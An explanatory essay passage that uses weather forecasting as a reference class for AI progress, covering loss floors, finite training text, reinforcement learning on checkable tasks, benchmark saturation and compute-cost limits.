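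The minimum loss a model can reach when predicting text does not limit its abilities. Suppose a text contains a multiplication of two random two-digit numbers, followed by the answer. Even a perfect model can't predict the numbers, which add 2 × ln 90 = 9.0 nats to its loss. The numbers determine the answer, but a model that can't multiply and spreads its guesses evenly over 100 possible answers loses another ln 100 = 4.6 nats. Learning to multiply removes that 4.6, but even a model that multiplies perfectly still loses the 9.0 nats from the numbers.

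Learning such a skill also barely changes the average loss. If sums like this make up one in 100,000 pieces of text, learning to multiply lowers the average by less than 0.00005.

Human ability does not set the limit either. A writer can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying the primes.

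In weather forecasting, the floor applies to the forecasts people want, whereas in language modelling it applies to a training task, and people want the skills the model learns from it. Some skills may still be hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge inside organisations is tacit and unwritten.

### Finite data and tasks that a computer can check

The hourly weather record that Subramanian's team trained on would come to about 79 trillion numbers at GraphCast's level of detail. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), only about four times as many. But much of the weather record is repetitive, while text comes from billions of people and covers far more subjects. This helps explain why language models could keep scaling after learned weather models began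 to overfit.

The supply of human-written text is also finite. Under Hoffmann's rule, the best amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, so if pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, developers need 2.2 times as much text each year. The amount people write doesn't grow that fast. At that rate, a stock ten times the size of today's training sets would last less than three years, and one a hundred times the size would last less than six. Epoch AI expected models to use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. This limit carries over from weather to pretraining on human text, though it arrives later than it does in weather.

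Developers can get around the limited supply of human text by using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it can grade thousands of a model's attempts. Automatic tests do the same for code. This training requires problems and compute, but no more human text.

Weather researchers can also generate data by simulation, but networks trained on that data learn the simulation's errors. A mathematical proof that passes a proof checker, by contrast, is valid. Tests for code are less reliable, because a faulty program can pass them. A computer can check many proofs in seconds, while a ten-day forecast made today can't be checked for ten days.

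Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules of chess and within hours played better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting experience, but this took over two decades because their mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand testing only gradually.

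Checking whether an answer passes or fails also gives limited information, on average at most one bit per attempt, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, an attempt gives 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% it gives about 0.01. Developers therefore need problems at many levels of difficulty, so that the model always has some it solves fairly often.

The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that human text does not limit what AI can do in such fields. As de Neufville notes, language models can now solve important open problems, and their training text can't have contained solutions that nobody had. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, which he cites as an example of how they underestimate AI. These are among the best-known open problems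 in mathematics, and each came with a million-dollar prize. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because it has precise questions, strict checks and a large literature of partial results.

Researchers are trying to make other kinds of work checkable. A year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. No one can observe what would have happened under the other result. The institute now tests models on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload from a saved position and replay with one thing changed. Nobody knows yet how well skill at Freeciv carries over to real policy.

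Learning more about drugs and economic policy often requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the burden of such experiments on society to limit how fast AI can learn in these fields. Developers there, much like weather centres, have to wait for real-world results.

### Scores that can't rise further

A score with a maximum can make steady progress look like a slowdown. In the formula from Thorpe's article, the gap between the anomaly correlation and 100% is proportional to the squared error. Halving a forecast's RMSE therefore raises a score of 80% by 15 points, to 95%, but raises a score of 98% by only 1.5 points, to 99.5%.

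The last few points on an AI benchmark can also matter a great deal. If an agent has to complete 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins the result, it succeeds 12% of the time at 90% reliability per step and 82% of the time at 99%. A nine-point gain on a test of single steps therefore makes the agent almost seven times as likely to finish the job. Once scores are high, the error rate is a better guide to progress than the score.

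Below some error rate, mistakes in the test make further progress hard to measure. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a higher score would be a sign that the model had learned the mistakes. Weather centres face the same problem when they score very short forecasts, because the analysis they use as a reference also has errors.

Replacing the test is also difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees a higher peak behind it. They consider this normal because it's hard to design a test for abilities that no system has yet.

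A high score may also be a poor measure of practical ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests legal knowledge more than the skills lawyers use with clients. A saturated benchmark therefore limits what researchers can measure, and it's poor evidence that ability has stopped growing or that a model can do the job.

### When the next gain stops being worth its price

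Costs limit AI as they limit weather forecasting, but the limit can be much higher. Suppose a system's yearly value V grows as C^k, where C is now the yearly spending on compute. An extra dollar then adds k × V/C dollars of value. If k is less than 1, extra spending pays until

C = k × V

Thompson and colleagues cited an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. If ten times as much computing made forecasts 10% more valuable, the country should spend up to about 4% of that value, or $1.3 billion a year, on computing for them. If ten times as much spending doubled the value of an AI model, its developer should spend up to 30% of the value it creates.

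If k is 1 or more, each increase in spending pays for the next, and developers can keep spending more until they run out of money, chips or customers. OpenAI argues that its compute and revenue have tripled together, which implies a k of 1. Ord objects that the revenue may have paid for the compute instead of resulting from it, so nobody has a good estimate of k. If k is below 1, there is a limit, but its position is unknown.

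Costs can also keep falling after accuracy stops improving. Learned weather models made each forecast much cheaper, and a similar change has reached forecasts of world events. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that is no more accurate than the team can answer questions that nobody would have paid the team to study. For instance, separating the effects of ten yes-or-no factors requires forecasting 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which would be impractical for a human team but affordable with an AI.

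### Weather forecasting as a reference class

People who make predictions often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Weather forecasting is an attractive reference class for AI because its record is long and well measured. Forecasts improved slowly and steadily, and new methods kept arriving when gains from old ones slowed.

Learned weather models are a closer comparison because they follow the same kind of scaling law as language models, probably until they run short of data. Weather forecasting gives good support for expecting AI progress to continue, but with each gain needing ever more compute, data and new ideas. Amodei's idea of diminishing returns to intelligence also supports this view.

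The argument against carrying these limits over to AI is that much of what made forecasting slow is peculiar to forecasting. There is one atmosphere, nobody can rerun or steer it, and public budgets paid for the computers. AI developers can generate checked examples in mathematics and code, and their training compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, compared with five years for forecasting. Better AI can also help build the next AI, a feedback loop that forecasting lacks. Amodei expects this feedback to matter less than people imagine, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to rise gradually. Readers of Amodei's essay replied that he gives no reason why progress should slow near the level of the best humans.

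Chess is an alternative to weather forecasting as a reference class for AI. Chess programs gained about 240 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute, and they kept improving after they passed the world champion. Like mathematics, chess has exact rules and immediate results.

Past predictions about AI also count against the weather comparison. According to Alexander, the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, even though their methods work well in other fields. He adds that some experts doubt there is a real anomaly, and one missed 5% forecast proves little. But repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters have been using reference classes that move too slowly.
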